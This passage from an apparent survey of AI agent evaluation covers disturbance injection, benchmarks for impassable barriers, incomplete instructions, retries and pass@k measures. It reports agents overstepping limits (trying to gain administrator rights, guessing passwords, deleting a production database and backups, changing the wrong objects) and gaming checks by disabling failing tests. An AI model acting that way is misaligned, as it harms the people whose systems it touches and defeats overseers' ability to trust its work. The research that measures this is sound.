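The last column better shows the effect of an undisturbed environment, because five of the ten disturbances imitate the agent's own errors, for instance by moving its click to the wrong place, and a clean environment would not prevent those. Pop-ups, alerts and unexpected app switches come from outside the agent. They lowered the 16 models' scores by an average of 10.7 points but did not lower people's scores.

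AnTrap counts a task as completed if any of three trials succeeds, which distorts the drop in completion rate that a disturbance causes. If a disturbance lowers an agent's chance of success on an easy task from 90% to 70%, its chance of succeeding at least once in three trials falls only from 99.9% to 97.3%. On a hard task, a fall from 10% to 5% becomes a fall from 27% to 14%. The published drops could therefore be larger or smaller than those a user with one attempt would see.

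Gan and colleagues also found that training in a clean environment can widen the gap between scores with and without disturbances. Such training raised GUI-Owl-7B's undisturbed score from 63.1% to 69.9%, but its score with disturbances such as pop-ups rose only from 43.2% to 45.3%, so the gap grew from 19.9 to 24.6 points. Training with the disturbances instead raised the disturbed score to 54.2%. They trained a separate copy of the model for each of the ten kinds of disturbance, and these copies averaged 69.5% on undisturbed tasks. Training did almost nothing for an agent caught in a loop of repeated screens, even when the training included such loops.

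The size of the drop also depends on how much noise the evaluator adds to the environment. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone with email, calendar, shopping and other apps. It added noise to 160 scenarios by making tools fail at random or change the form of input they required, and by sending irrelevant events such as spam emails. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 31.2% of the scenarios with no noise, 35.0% with low noise, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% with high noise. With 160 scenarios, chance alone can move a score by several points. This probably explains the rise at low noise and could account for some of the 7.4-point drop at the default level, but the 23-point drop with high noise is too large for chance alone to explain.

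*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) ran an even harsher test, introducing faults into calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The average task completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Many of the faults were permanent, so this is a stress test rather than a forecast for ordinary use. The paper also tested two sizes of the same open model, and the 120-billion-parameter version kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter one.

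Most benchmarks also pause the environment while the model generates its response. In Gaia2, the simulated clock keeps running, and some tasks require an action at a particular moment, such as ordering a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes. Froger and colleagues ran these tasks twice, once with the model's real response time and once as if it answered instantly. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting completed 34.4% with instant answers and 0.0% with real response times, so pausing the environment can account for an agent's entire score on such tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 26.7% with instant answers and 8.1% with real response times.

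### Problems the agent cannot fix

Some disturbances make a task impossible until someone else steps in, and a useful agent then has to stop and ask. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ImpasseBench. The benchmark starts from 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks from ten Python projects and adds one of twelve problems at a time. Six are lasting barriers, such as a disk the agent cannot write to. Three prevent testing but still allow a useful edit, two clear after a retry or two, and in the last, the reported bug is already gone. Every task also has an undisturbed version. Eight models made 19,371 runs in total, each limited to 80 steps.

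For each run with a lasting barrier, a program marked the step at which the agent had enough evidence that it needed help. In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to edit a folder that belonged to the system's administrator. By the agent's fifth step, the system had refused the edit, shown who owned the folder and refused a change of permissions. The agent kept trying to write to the folder, tried to gain administrator rights, disabled the failing test and finally ran out of steps.

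Agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs with a lasting barrier, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made 38.9 more tool calls on average, and in 34.0% of runs they continued until the harness stopped them. In 3.9% of runs they tried something unsafe, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, and every attempt the researchers detected came after the agent had gathered enough evidence. The agents could instead have submitted their work and honestly marked it as unverified.

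Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for asking a person for help, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that continued until the harness stopped them fell to 6.7%, and unsafe attempts after the evidence were down to 0.7%. The tool also made some agents give up too soon. In ten runs with a temporary fault, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent asked for help without having fixed anything, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

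A completion rate doesn't capture most of this, because while the barrier stands, the run counts as a failure whether the agent asks for help at step 8 or spends 80 steps guessing passwords. In deployment, asking can lead to a finished task. To measure how often it does, a further experiment used a script that removed the barrier when Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help and let it continue. A monitor that reminded the model of the evidence raised the share of runs in which it asked from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share of repairs completed from 7.6% to 21.8%. The model's success on undisturbed tasks hardly changed.

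A test's rules can determine whether a barrier is lasting. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success on tasks with a locked file rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. An evaluator should give the agent the same permissions it will have in deployment.

### Live websites and saved copies

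Benchmarks often use saved or simulated websites because live ones change. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026) tests extraction methods on pages saved in the early 2010s and on the live versions of the same pages in November 2025. It took ten pages from each of ten websites and kept only those where the fact to be extracted had stayed the same. On the live pages, the average F1 score, which combines the share of extracted facts that are right with the share of right facts that were found, fell by 15% to 17% for existing methods and by 8% to 9% for the paper's own method. The test covers only one part of an agent's work, finding a value on a page. The gap of more than ten years is also far longer than most benchmarks leave between saving a page and testing on it. On the other hand, the selection left out every page whose content had changed or disappeared, and those may be the hardest.

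On the live web, an evaluator can test only one version of a site at a time, and that version can change between runs. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built six versions of three simulated websites, in styles from different periods of the web, and set the same 231 goals on each. The content stays fixed, so differences in scores come from the design and workings of the site. They found that agents relying on screenshots were sensitive to the version, and that agents relying on the page's text became brittle after training on a single version.

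*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases, bookings and job applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of them and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%, far below their published scores on simulated websites and computers. The gap reflects differences in difficulty and grading as well as the effect of live websites. *ClawBench* is easier than the open web in one respect, because it excludes tasks that require a code sent to a phone or a check of government identity documents.

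Simulated devices can also be too reliable. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated matched scenarios in a simulator and in real smart homes. The simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, but a camera recorded 42 failures in the real lights that lasted less than a second, which a check of the final state would have missed. Such a brief fault could matter for a warning light, even if it might not for a bedroom lamp.

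### Failures that say nothing about the agent

Live environments also break in ways no agent could overcome. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104, including all those the models disagreed on. In 4.7% of the runs the task was broken, and in another 10.7% the agent succeeded but the grader rejected its work.

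In AssistantBench, whose agents search the open web, 5 of 23 recorded failures were broken tasks, caused by dead search engines and CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out automated visitors). The other four benchmarks had 2 broken tasks among 127 failures, and isolation did not prevent either. One asked for the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. The sample contains only recorded failures, so it can't show how often the benchmarks wrongly recorded a success.

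Whether a CAPTCHA block is a flaw in the test depends on what the score is for. A customer doesn't get a restaurant booking if the site blocks the agent, so a forecast for that customer should count the failure. In a comparison of two models, such blocks add noise, and they can reverse the ranking if one model happens to be blocked more often. ClawBench generally counts them as failures, which suits a forecast better than a comparison of the models' abilities.

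Internet access can also inflate scores. Dong and colleagues warn that an agent may find the benchmark's own answers, or close copies of its tasks, during a run. The evaluator can allow only approved addresses on a simulated site, but searching is part of the skill being tested on the live web, so Dong and colleagues recommend putting dates on tasks and answers there.

Open access can also harm outsiders, because an agent on a live website can send messages or make bookings that real people then have to deal with. Chen and colleagues mention several recent incidents in which agents reached beyond the environment they were deployed in.

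ClawBench reduces this kind of risk by letting the agent use the real website but blocking the final request that would place an order or send an application. The block worked in all of the designers' own trial runs. It covers only the final request they identified for each task, so it would not stop an agent from doing harm earlier in the task.

### Controls

The most informative design pairs each disturbed run with an undisturbed one. Mazumder and Lia do this by recording every response from the agent's tools, then running the agent again with one response changed. The agent receives these responses until it makes a different call, and from then on its calls go to the real tools. Both the disturbed and undisturbed versions need several trials.

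Random disturbances should come from a seed, a number that fixes which faults occur and when. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes schedules in which the seed varies by task and step, so tasks do not all share the same pattern of faults, but anyone can repeat a run exactly. The researchers use the same seeds for every method they compare. The evaluator should also check that each planned fault happened. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, 118 of the 2,100 planned faults never occurred because the agent did not make the relevant call.

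Many injection experiments put a fault in every disturbed run, which shows how well an agent copes with trouble but not how often it will meet any. The deployment's own logs can supply the missing number. If a share q of real runs meets a certain disturbance, then:

condition effect = q × (undisturbed completion rate − disturbed completion rate)

Interruptions lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on AnTrap by 9.4 points. If they occurred in one in five real runs, they would lower the average score by about 1.9 points. The 40-point drop on WebVoyager would shrink to 0.8 points if network errors occurred in 2% of runs. When several disturbances can occur but rarely do so together, the evaluator can add up their effects.

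Deliberately injecting a fault and weighting the result by the fault's natural rate takes fewer runs than waiting for it to occur, since a fault with a 2% rate would appear in only about two of 100 ordinary runs. The injected faults need to resemble the real ones, though. For example, replacing silent gaps in the data with clear error messages would make an agent look safer than it is.

Reports should count agent failures and infrastructure failures separately. Dong and colleagues sort recorded failures into four groups: real agent failures, successes that the grader rejected, broken tasks and unclear cases. An injected fault with a known way around it is part of the test, so failing to recover from it is an agent failure. An unplanned outage of the model's provider is an infrastructure failure, unless the score is meant as a forecast that includes such outages. Froger and colleagues keep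 outages and rate limits out of Gaia2's results by pausing the simulated clock until the model responds.

Suppose 100 trials give 60 successes, 32 agent failures and 8 infrastructure failures. The completion rate is 60% if every trial counts and 65% if the evaluator excludes the infrastructure failures. Excluding them can bias the result, because long, difficult runs are more likely to hit an outage. Rerunning those trials from the start is usually better, provided the evaluator sets the rule for reruns before seeing any scores.

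## Incomplete and complete instructions

An agent in a clean environment can still fail because the person who set the task left something out. For example, a manager might ask for a list of the top customers without saying whether to rank them by revenue or number of orders, or a programmer might ask for a fix and mention only later that it must also work on Windows. This is called underspecification, meaning that the instructions lack information the agent needs to complete the task as intended. Benchmark designers try to fill these gaps before testing.

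### How benchmark instructions become complete

Designers who invent a task can list every requirement the grader will check, but those who collect tasks from real work have to repair or discard many of the original requests, because people often write for a reader who already knows the project. In 2024, for example, OpenAI hired professional developers to audit SWE-bench's bug reports and released a subset of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified. Buchanan and colleagues point out that this kind of filtering shrinks a benchmark instead of repairing it. The remaining tasks are fairer, but they are a poor guide to how agents handle bug reports that a developer would need to ask about.

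Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, rewrote incomplete requests instead of discarding them. They started from recordings of vibe coding, in which a developer builds software by talking to an AI agent. For each piece of work, a language model read the full conversations and the finished code, then wrote a single statement of every requirement that still applied at the end. A second model checked the statement against the transcripts. The statements for the 242 tasks from public projects average 374 words.

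An agent in this test therefore starts with what the original developer settled over a whole conversation. Even so, the best of 12 model-harness combinations, Kimi K3 in Codex, completed only 39.3% of the tasks.

### What people leave out of their requests

Each requirement in these statements cites the messages it came from, which shows when developers mentioned it. In 87.6% of the tasks, at least one requirement came from a message after the first. Lu and colleagues also had the model write new statements for 54 tasks from less material, then compared each version with a separate list of the requirements:

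| Material available to the model | Requirements fully covered, work over several sessions | Requirements fully covered, work in one session |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message only | 26% | 49% |
| First session only | 54% | 78% |
| Everything | 75% | 78% |

The bottom row is below 100% partly because the comparison did not count loose paraphrases of requirements as matches. The opening message supplied about a third as many requirements as that row for work over several sessions, and nearly two-thirds as many for work in a single session.

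Asking a question at the start could not have recovered all the remaining requirements, because some did not exist yet. Of the 40 later sessions, 33 substantively changed the requirements, and many replaced something the developer had asked for earlier. However, the comparison covers only the instructions and does not measure how often agents complete the work when given just the opening message.

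Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCodeBench*, tested current models on 100 coding tasks paired with simulated users who reveal further requirements as the work proceeds. One user is a shop owner who cannot install software, and another is a student who wants an explanation of the fix. A run passes only if the code works and the agent meets every requirement. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 48%, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 39%. Across many models, about a fifth of the runs that passed the task's own tests still failed the user's additional requirements.

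Late disclosure does not seem to have caused most of the difficulty. GPT-6 Luna passed 19% of the tasks when the user revealed the requirements gradually and 20% when the first message stated them all. When Wang and colleagues removed the additional requirements, it passed 45%. They ran each version only once, so they could easily have missed an effect of a few points. The 26-point gain over gradual disclosure is probably larger than it would be for a random set of tasks, because the screening was meant to keep tasks that Luna solved in their original form and failed once adapted.

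The simulated users also eventually volunteered every requirement, so an agent never had to notice for itself that something was missing, as it would have to with many real requests.

### Deleting information from finished tasks

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, ran a comparison in which nobody volunteers the missing information. They took well-specified tasks from three existing benchmarks and deleted parts of the instructions. MCP-Atlas tests the use of many different tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro sets difficult bug fixes in real projects. The deleted information was of four kinds:

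- Goal: what to produce, or what counts as finished. "Write the summary" leaves open which summary and for whom.
- Constraint: a rule, threshold or method, such as what makes someone a "top" customer.
- Input: which file, database or tool to use.
- Context: background knowledge, such as a company's jargon or which group of people "the team" refers to.

A language model first marked every piece of information that could be removed from a task. It gave each piece a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how badly a wrong value would damage the result (criticality) and for how easily an agent could work out the right value (guessability). These scores set the order of priority:

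priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file might score 1 for criticality and 0 for guessability, which gives it the highest priority, 1. The name of an input file might be just as critical, but an agent could find it by listing the folder, so its guessability and priority are both 0.5.

The model then rewrote the task without one or two of these pieces. In one example, the original instruction was to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of pay rates. The reduced version still named both files and the columns of the finished spreadsheet but omitted the calculation.

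A model's prediction of what matters may be wrong, so the researchers ran agents on each reduced version, or variant, and classified it by the results. They called a variant outcome-critical if every trial failed, divergent if at least one succeeded but the results varied, and benign if every trial reached the same successful result. They discarded variants that had become a different but legitimate task. For example, deleting the age range from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves a clear request for all users.

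The final set has 285 variants: 100 each from MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, and 85 from TheAgentCompany. This table shows some of the results, counting a task as completed if any of three trials succeeded (pass@3):

| Benchmark and model | Full instructions | Reduced instructions | Reduced, but able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
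| MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.5% | 31.8% | 38.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |

On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 lost 53 points when information was missing and regained 31 of them by asking a simulated user. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 lost only 17 points, perhaps because an agent can often infer a missing detail from the surrounding code. Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 11% of those trials and gained nothing from asking, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and gained 22 points.

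The recovery is probably larger than most users would see, because the agents that could ask questions were also told that the task might be missing critical information and that they should ask for it. Few people who forget a detail give the agent such a warning.

However, the released variants may be easier than ordinary vague requests, because Pu and colleagues made them only by deleting details. In a side experiment on TheAgentCompany, they also replaced the details with vague phrases such as "the file". Gemini 3 Flash completed 29.6% of the tasks after deletion and 19.2% after vague replacement. They suggest that a vague phrase encourages the agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while a missing detail is easier to notice.

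### Gaps that appear during the work

Some gaps in instructions become visible only after the agent has started. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks built around such gaps, called blockers. Half the tasks are software changes, and half involve writing a database query in SQL to answer a question. Each task has three to five blockers. Of the blockers overall, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions. Each blocker has exactly one right answer, which the agent cannot find in the files and is very unlikely to guess.

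An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 on the SQL tasks confirmed that most blockers surface during the work. The model asked about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, compared with 11% when it had only the written task.

One of the SQL tasks is to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but the instructions don't define "quick". Suppose the agent finds the length of each stop in the tables, but no definition there either. If it guessed a cutoff of 25 seconds, the query would run without an error and return a plausible number. The agent would have no sign that anything was wrong, but the grader would reject the answer.

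The agent could instead use a tool called ask_human to ask what duration counts as a quick pit stop. A language model behind the tool compares the question with a list of expected questions for each blocker and, if one matches, returns the stored answer. The agent then puts that threshold into its query. A broad request for more details would get only the reply "irrelevant question". To pass, the agent also has to resolve every other blocker in the task.

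Trinh and colleagues measure the quality of an agent's questions with a score called Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four blockers and the agent asks five questions, three of which each resolve a different blocker. Precision is 60%, recall is 75%, and Ask-F1 is about 67%, but the agent still fails the task because one blocker remains. Asking about everything doesn't produce a high score. An agent that needed 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers would have a precision of 8% and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

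The researchers compared pass@3 with all the answers supplied at the start and with the agent having to ask for them.

| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, had to ask | SQL, Ask-F1 | Software, full information | Software, had to ask | Software, Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
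| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |

Two slightly newer models did better than the earlier ones on software tasks when they had to ask for missing information. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 15% of the software tasks and 39% of the SQL tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed 32% and 27%. There are no scores for these two models with full information, so the size of their drop is unknown.

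Ask-F1 and completion rate can rank models differently. On software tasks, Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models in the table but completed the most tasks. Only 26% of its questions were relevant, which lowered its Ask-F1, but irrelevant questions do not cause a task to fail.

The number of blockers in each task also contributes to the large drops. Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of the SQL blockers. If it resolved each one independently, it would resolve all four in a typical task in only 0.612⁴ ≈ 14% of trials, compared with 61.2% if the task had only one.

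### Why the drops are not forecasts

Both LHAW and HiL-Bench contain tasks chosen so that missing information would make a large difference. For HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model came close to 90% with all the answers supplied. This selection suits their aim of measuring judgment separately from technical skill, but it also guarantees a large difference between pass rates with full information and with no chance to ask.

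The 100% scores in LHAW also result from how the tasks were selected. Pu and colleagues used only MCP-Atlas tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had all passed, so these three models score 100% with full instructions by definition. New trials would probably give slightly lower scores. They selected SWE-Bench Pro tasks by a similar rule, and the three models used for that selection have reported scores of 88% to 96%.

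The average score with reduced instructions depends on the mix of variants. On MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues chose 50% outcome-critical, 30% divergent and 20% benign variants. Opus 4.5 completed 14%, 73% and 90% of these respectively, which gives its overall score:

0.50 × 14% + 0.30 × 73% + 0.20 × 90% ≈ 47%

Suppose that in some deployment only 10% of incomplete requests lacked something critical, 20% were divergent and 70% were benign. The same agent would then complete:

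0.10 × 14% + 0.20 × 73% + 0.70 × 90% = 79%

The choice of mix affects GPT-5.2's result on SWE-Bench Pro even more. GPT-5.2 completed none of the outcome-critical variants and all of the divergent and benign ones, as would happen if its own trials had determined the classes. Its overall score of 69% would then just be the share of variants that Pu and colleagues took from the divergent and benign classes (34 plus 35 out of 100).

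The drops in completion rate therefore show how sensitive an agent is to missing information that matters to the task. As with injected faults, predicting completion rates in real use also requires knowing how often real requests leave out such information.

### Acting on the wrong target

Wrong guesses can be destructive on a live computer system, unlike in the pit stop example, where they only produce a wrong number. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which an agent reportedly deleted a company's production database and its backups while working on the company's test system. The instruction had not limited the agent to the test system.

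The UnderSpecBench benchmark has 69 kinds of routine maintenance task, such as deleting an old branch of a project or restarting a service. Each comes in 32 wordings, for 2,208 prompts. The environment and the correct action stay the same across wordings, but the wordings differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or production system. A program compares the environment before and after each run to identify what the agent changed.

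When agents acted, they changed the wrong object in 9.6% of runs if the instruction named the target exactly, and in 75.1% if it used the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one". Agents were not much more cautious with the vaguest descriptions. They still acted in 59.5% of runs, compared with 70.9% when the target was named exactly. Placing the same operation on a shared or production system made almost no difference.

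The five combinations of model and harness changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted.

These figures are not accident rates for ordinary use, because the vaguest wordings were written to match several objects, the agents ran without asking for permission, and the models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4, are no longer the strongest available. A completion rate would hide much of the danger, as it did with ImpasseBench's barriers, because an agent that stops to ask which branch the user meant scores zero if nobody is there to answer, the same as one that deletes the wrong branch.

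### When the tests check more than the instructions say

Incomplete instructions can also make an agent look worse than it is. This happened in query-optimize, where the instructions didn't mention a rule against changing the database file. Buchanan and colleagues found such mismatches between instructions and tests in 57% of the 28 tasks they repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Some of these mismatches caused a great deal of valid work to fail. In five tasks, agents passed at most 15% of trials before the repair and more than 50% afterwards. These five tasks account for about 63% of the total change in pass rates across the repaired tasks. Some repairs did not raise scores because they made overly lenient tests stricter.

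To estimate how often tests reject correct work, Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra judge code written by GPT-5.6 Terra. On a sample of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the official tests rejected 32.5% of the solutions Astra judged correct and accepted 40.0% of those it judged wrong. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the overall pass rate of 54.7% was close to the 53.3% of solutions that Astra judged correct. A completion rate can therefore be about right even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong.

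Tests written by a language model can be even stricter. Lu and colleagues found that, in 30 of their own tasks, the first version of the tests rejected 68% of Terra's correct solutions. Some tests checked for the names of internal functions that appeared only in the original developer's code. The figure fell to 34% after an agent attempted each task from the written statement alone and the tests were corrected where they gave the wrong result on its work, but the share of wrong solutions that passed rose from 8.1% to 24.3%. All 30 tasks had tests that needed changes, so the rates for the whole benchmark may be lower.

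Failing an agent for missing an unstated requirement is fair only if the agent could have found the requirement in the environment or asked someone about it. Otherwise, the failure is due to a flaw in the benchmark.

### Controls

To measure the effect of incomplete instructions, an evaluator should run each task in three versions with the same grader: with full instructions, with reduced instructions and nobody to ask, and with reduced instructions and a user who can answer questions. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 loses 53 points when it has nobody to ask and 22 points when it can ask a user. The 53-point loss is more relevant to an agent that works overnight, and the 22-point loss to one whose user is at the keyboard. The full-instruction trials should be new, because reusing the trials that were used to select the tasks would inflate the loss.

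The agent should also have the same way to ask for clarification as it will have in deployment. Ji and colleagues found that the model Codex-5.1-mini asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's Codex harness but only 10.5% with the OpenCode harness. They suspect that the Codex harness makes asking a more obvious option. A warning that information may be missing belongs in the test only if the deployed agent will receive the same warning.

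Questions take up the user's time, so the evaluator should penalize them. Otherwise, an agent that asks about everything could get the best score. Pu and colleagues provide enough data to estimate a reasonable penalty. In one version of their test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was present and waiting to answer questions. In another, they told it that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure.

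| What the agent was told about the user | Questions in 300 trials | Average progress on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |
| Very busy | 124 | 56.0% |

The additional 142 questions, or 0.47 per trial, raised average progress by 8.9 points, which is about 19 points per question. If partial progress has proportional value, the additional questions are worthwhile as long as the burden on the user of answering one is less than about a fifth of the value of a finished task.

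Penalizing poor questions during training can also improve the questions an agent asks. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a bonus for the share of blockers it found. Its questions and completion rate improved on tasks it had not seen. Training only on SQL tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

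Evaluators should base the amount of information they remove on real requests. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that developers' opening messages often lack a third or more of the final requirements, whereas LHAW removes only one or two pieces of information per task. An evaluator could sample past requests from the deployment, list the requirements the finished work had to meet, and mark those missing from the first message. Sorting the missing requirements by whether the agent could have found them itself would give realistic weights for the calculation above. Requirements the user had not yet thought of need a separate category, because no question at the start would have revealed them.

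Simulated users also need testing, because their mistakes look like the agent's. Trinh and colleagues compared the model behind ask_human with human judgments and found that it recognised 91% of valid questions. A typical task needs four questions, and at that rate the model would recognise all four on the first attempt only about 69% of the time (0.91⁴). The agent can rephrase a rejected question, but the rejection still lowers its precision. To limit the problem, the team reviewed any task in which the model recognised fewer than 80% of valid questions and added expected phrasings until it recognised more than 85%.

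Wang and colleagues describe a different kind of mistake. An agent had already fixed a bug and run the tests, but the simulated user saw an empty list of changes and kept asking for fresh evidence. The agent spent three more turns checking the same files before the run passed. With a tighter budget, the run might have failed because of the simulator.

A simulated user can also be too helpful. In LHAW, it has the complete original instructions and can supply the exact missing value, while a real person may not know the answer or may reply hours later. Having real users answer the agent's questions on a small sample of the tasks, with the same grading, would show how much of the measured recovery depends on immediate, exact answers.

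## Repeated attempts and feedback from the grader

An agent can recover from a gap in the instructions by asking a question, or by guessing, looking at the result and trying again. Many benchmarks allow the second approach in some form, and people call all the forms "retries", although they have very different effects on a score.

Suppose an agent has to change a customer's flight. It might send the date in the wrong format, read the error message and correct the date within the same trial. The evaluator might instead restore the original booking and let the agent start over. The grader might report that the booking is wrong and allow another submission. Or the evaluator might run the agent in five copies of the airline environment and keep the run that ends with the right booking.

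| Form of retry | What the next attempt starts with | Can a deployed agent use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction within a trial | The agent's full history and everything it has changed | Yes, if its tools reveal the error |
| Restart from a clean state | The original files and records, sometimes with notes from the failed attempt | Only where someone can undo all the changes |
| New submission after grader feedback | The agent's earlier work and a verdict on it | Only if an equally informative check exists at work |
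| Many trials, one of them chosen | The original state, with no memory of other trials | Only if the agent can work on separate copies and the choice does not require the answer key |

Letting a single trial run longer gives the agent more chances to correct itself, but this is a change of budget and does not belong in the table.

### Corrections within a trial

Agents can usually correct errors during real work, so a test that forbids correction can make an agent look worse than it would be in use. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots controlled by language-model agents, describes a matched comparison of a robot system called DynaHarness. The system completed 74.0% of 800 simulated episodes when it could respond to a failed step by changing its plan or switching to another skill, and 63.9% with those responses disabled.

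In the other comparison, GPT-5.2 wrote programs for a simulated robot arm. When the model could submit only one program, it stacked cubes in 45% of 100 trials. When it could read the program's output and revise the program, it succeeded in 69%. On the simpler task of lifting a cube, it succeeded in 87% with or without revision. A warehouse robot would produce similar output, so the figures with revision better predict how the model would perform there.

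Corrections are less straightforward when they involve people. Qin and colleagues also describe a physical robot, controlled by GPT-5.5, that played 33 poker hands. It completed four, but only one without a retry or a request for human help. The completion rate should be 12% if the robot's owner will have someone standing by, and 3% otherwise.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Pass@1 is the average chance that a single trial succeeds. With repeated, independent trials, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

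Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k for customer service in *τ-bench*, when programming benchmarks were already using pass@k. They argued that pass@k suits work where the aim is to find one solution that tests can recognise, while a shop needs its agent to handle the same request properly every time.

If each trial at a task succeeds with probability p, then pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The evaluator doesn't know p, so has to estimate both from n trials, of which c succeeded:

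pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. The benchmark's figure is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five trials, and k is 3. There are ten ways to choose three trials from the five. Only one choice contains all three successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 10%. Every choice contains at least one success, because there are only two failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

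Substituting the observed rate, 3/5, for p in the formulas gives biased estimates. For a task with a true success rate of 60% and five trials, this gives an average pass^3 of 30.0%, when the correct value is 21.6%, and an average pass@3 of 87.6%, when the correct value is 93.6%. The formulas with C(n, k) are unbiased, meaning that their estimates are correct on average.

Even a perfectly measured pass@1 does not determine the other two. Consider two sets of tasks on which an agent has the same average:

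| Task set | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 60% chance | 60% | 93.6% | 21.6% |
| Half are certain, half have a 20% chance | 60% | 74.4% | 50.4% |

In the second set, pass@3 is the average of 100% and 48.8% (1 − 0.8³), and pass^3 is the average of 100% and 0.8% (0.2³). With an average success rate of 60%, pass@3 can range from 60% to 93.6%, and pass^3 from 21.6% to 60%. Both depend on how the agent's chance of success varies between tasks, so measuring either one requires repeated trials.

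In real task sets, an agent's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and much less reliable on others.

*Embodied Playground* (2026) shows the same pattern in a current model. It gave GPT-6 Astra 100 simulated robot tasks, each under four starting conditions, with a second attempt in a fresh session whenever the first failed. The first attempts solved 64 of the 400 cases (16%). At the same rate, the 336 second attempts would have solved about 54 more, but they solved 27. Cases that an agent has already failed tend to be the harder ones, so a second attempt is less likely to succeed than the first attempt's success rate suggests.

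Which measure to use depends on the work. If each customer brings a different request and the agent handles it once, pass@1 estimates the share of customers it will serve successfully. If the agent has to produce the same report every weekday, pass^5 estimates the chance of a week without a failure. A user with only one attempt would generally see lower success rates than the pass@3 results of LHAW and HiL-Bench.

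### How consistent agents are

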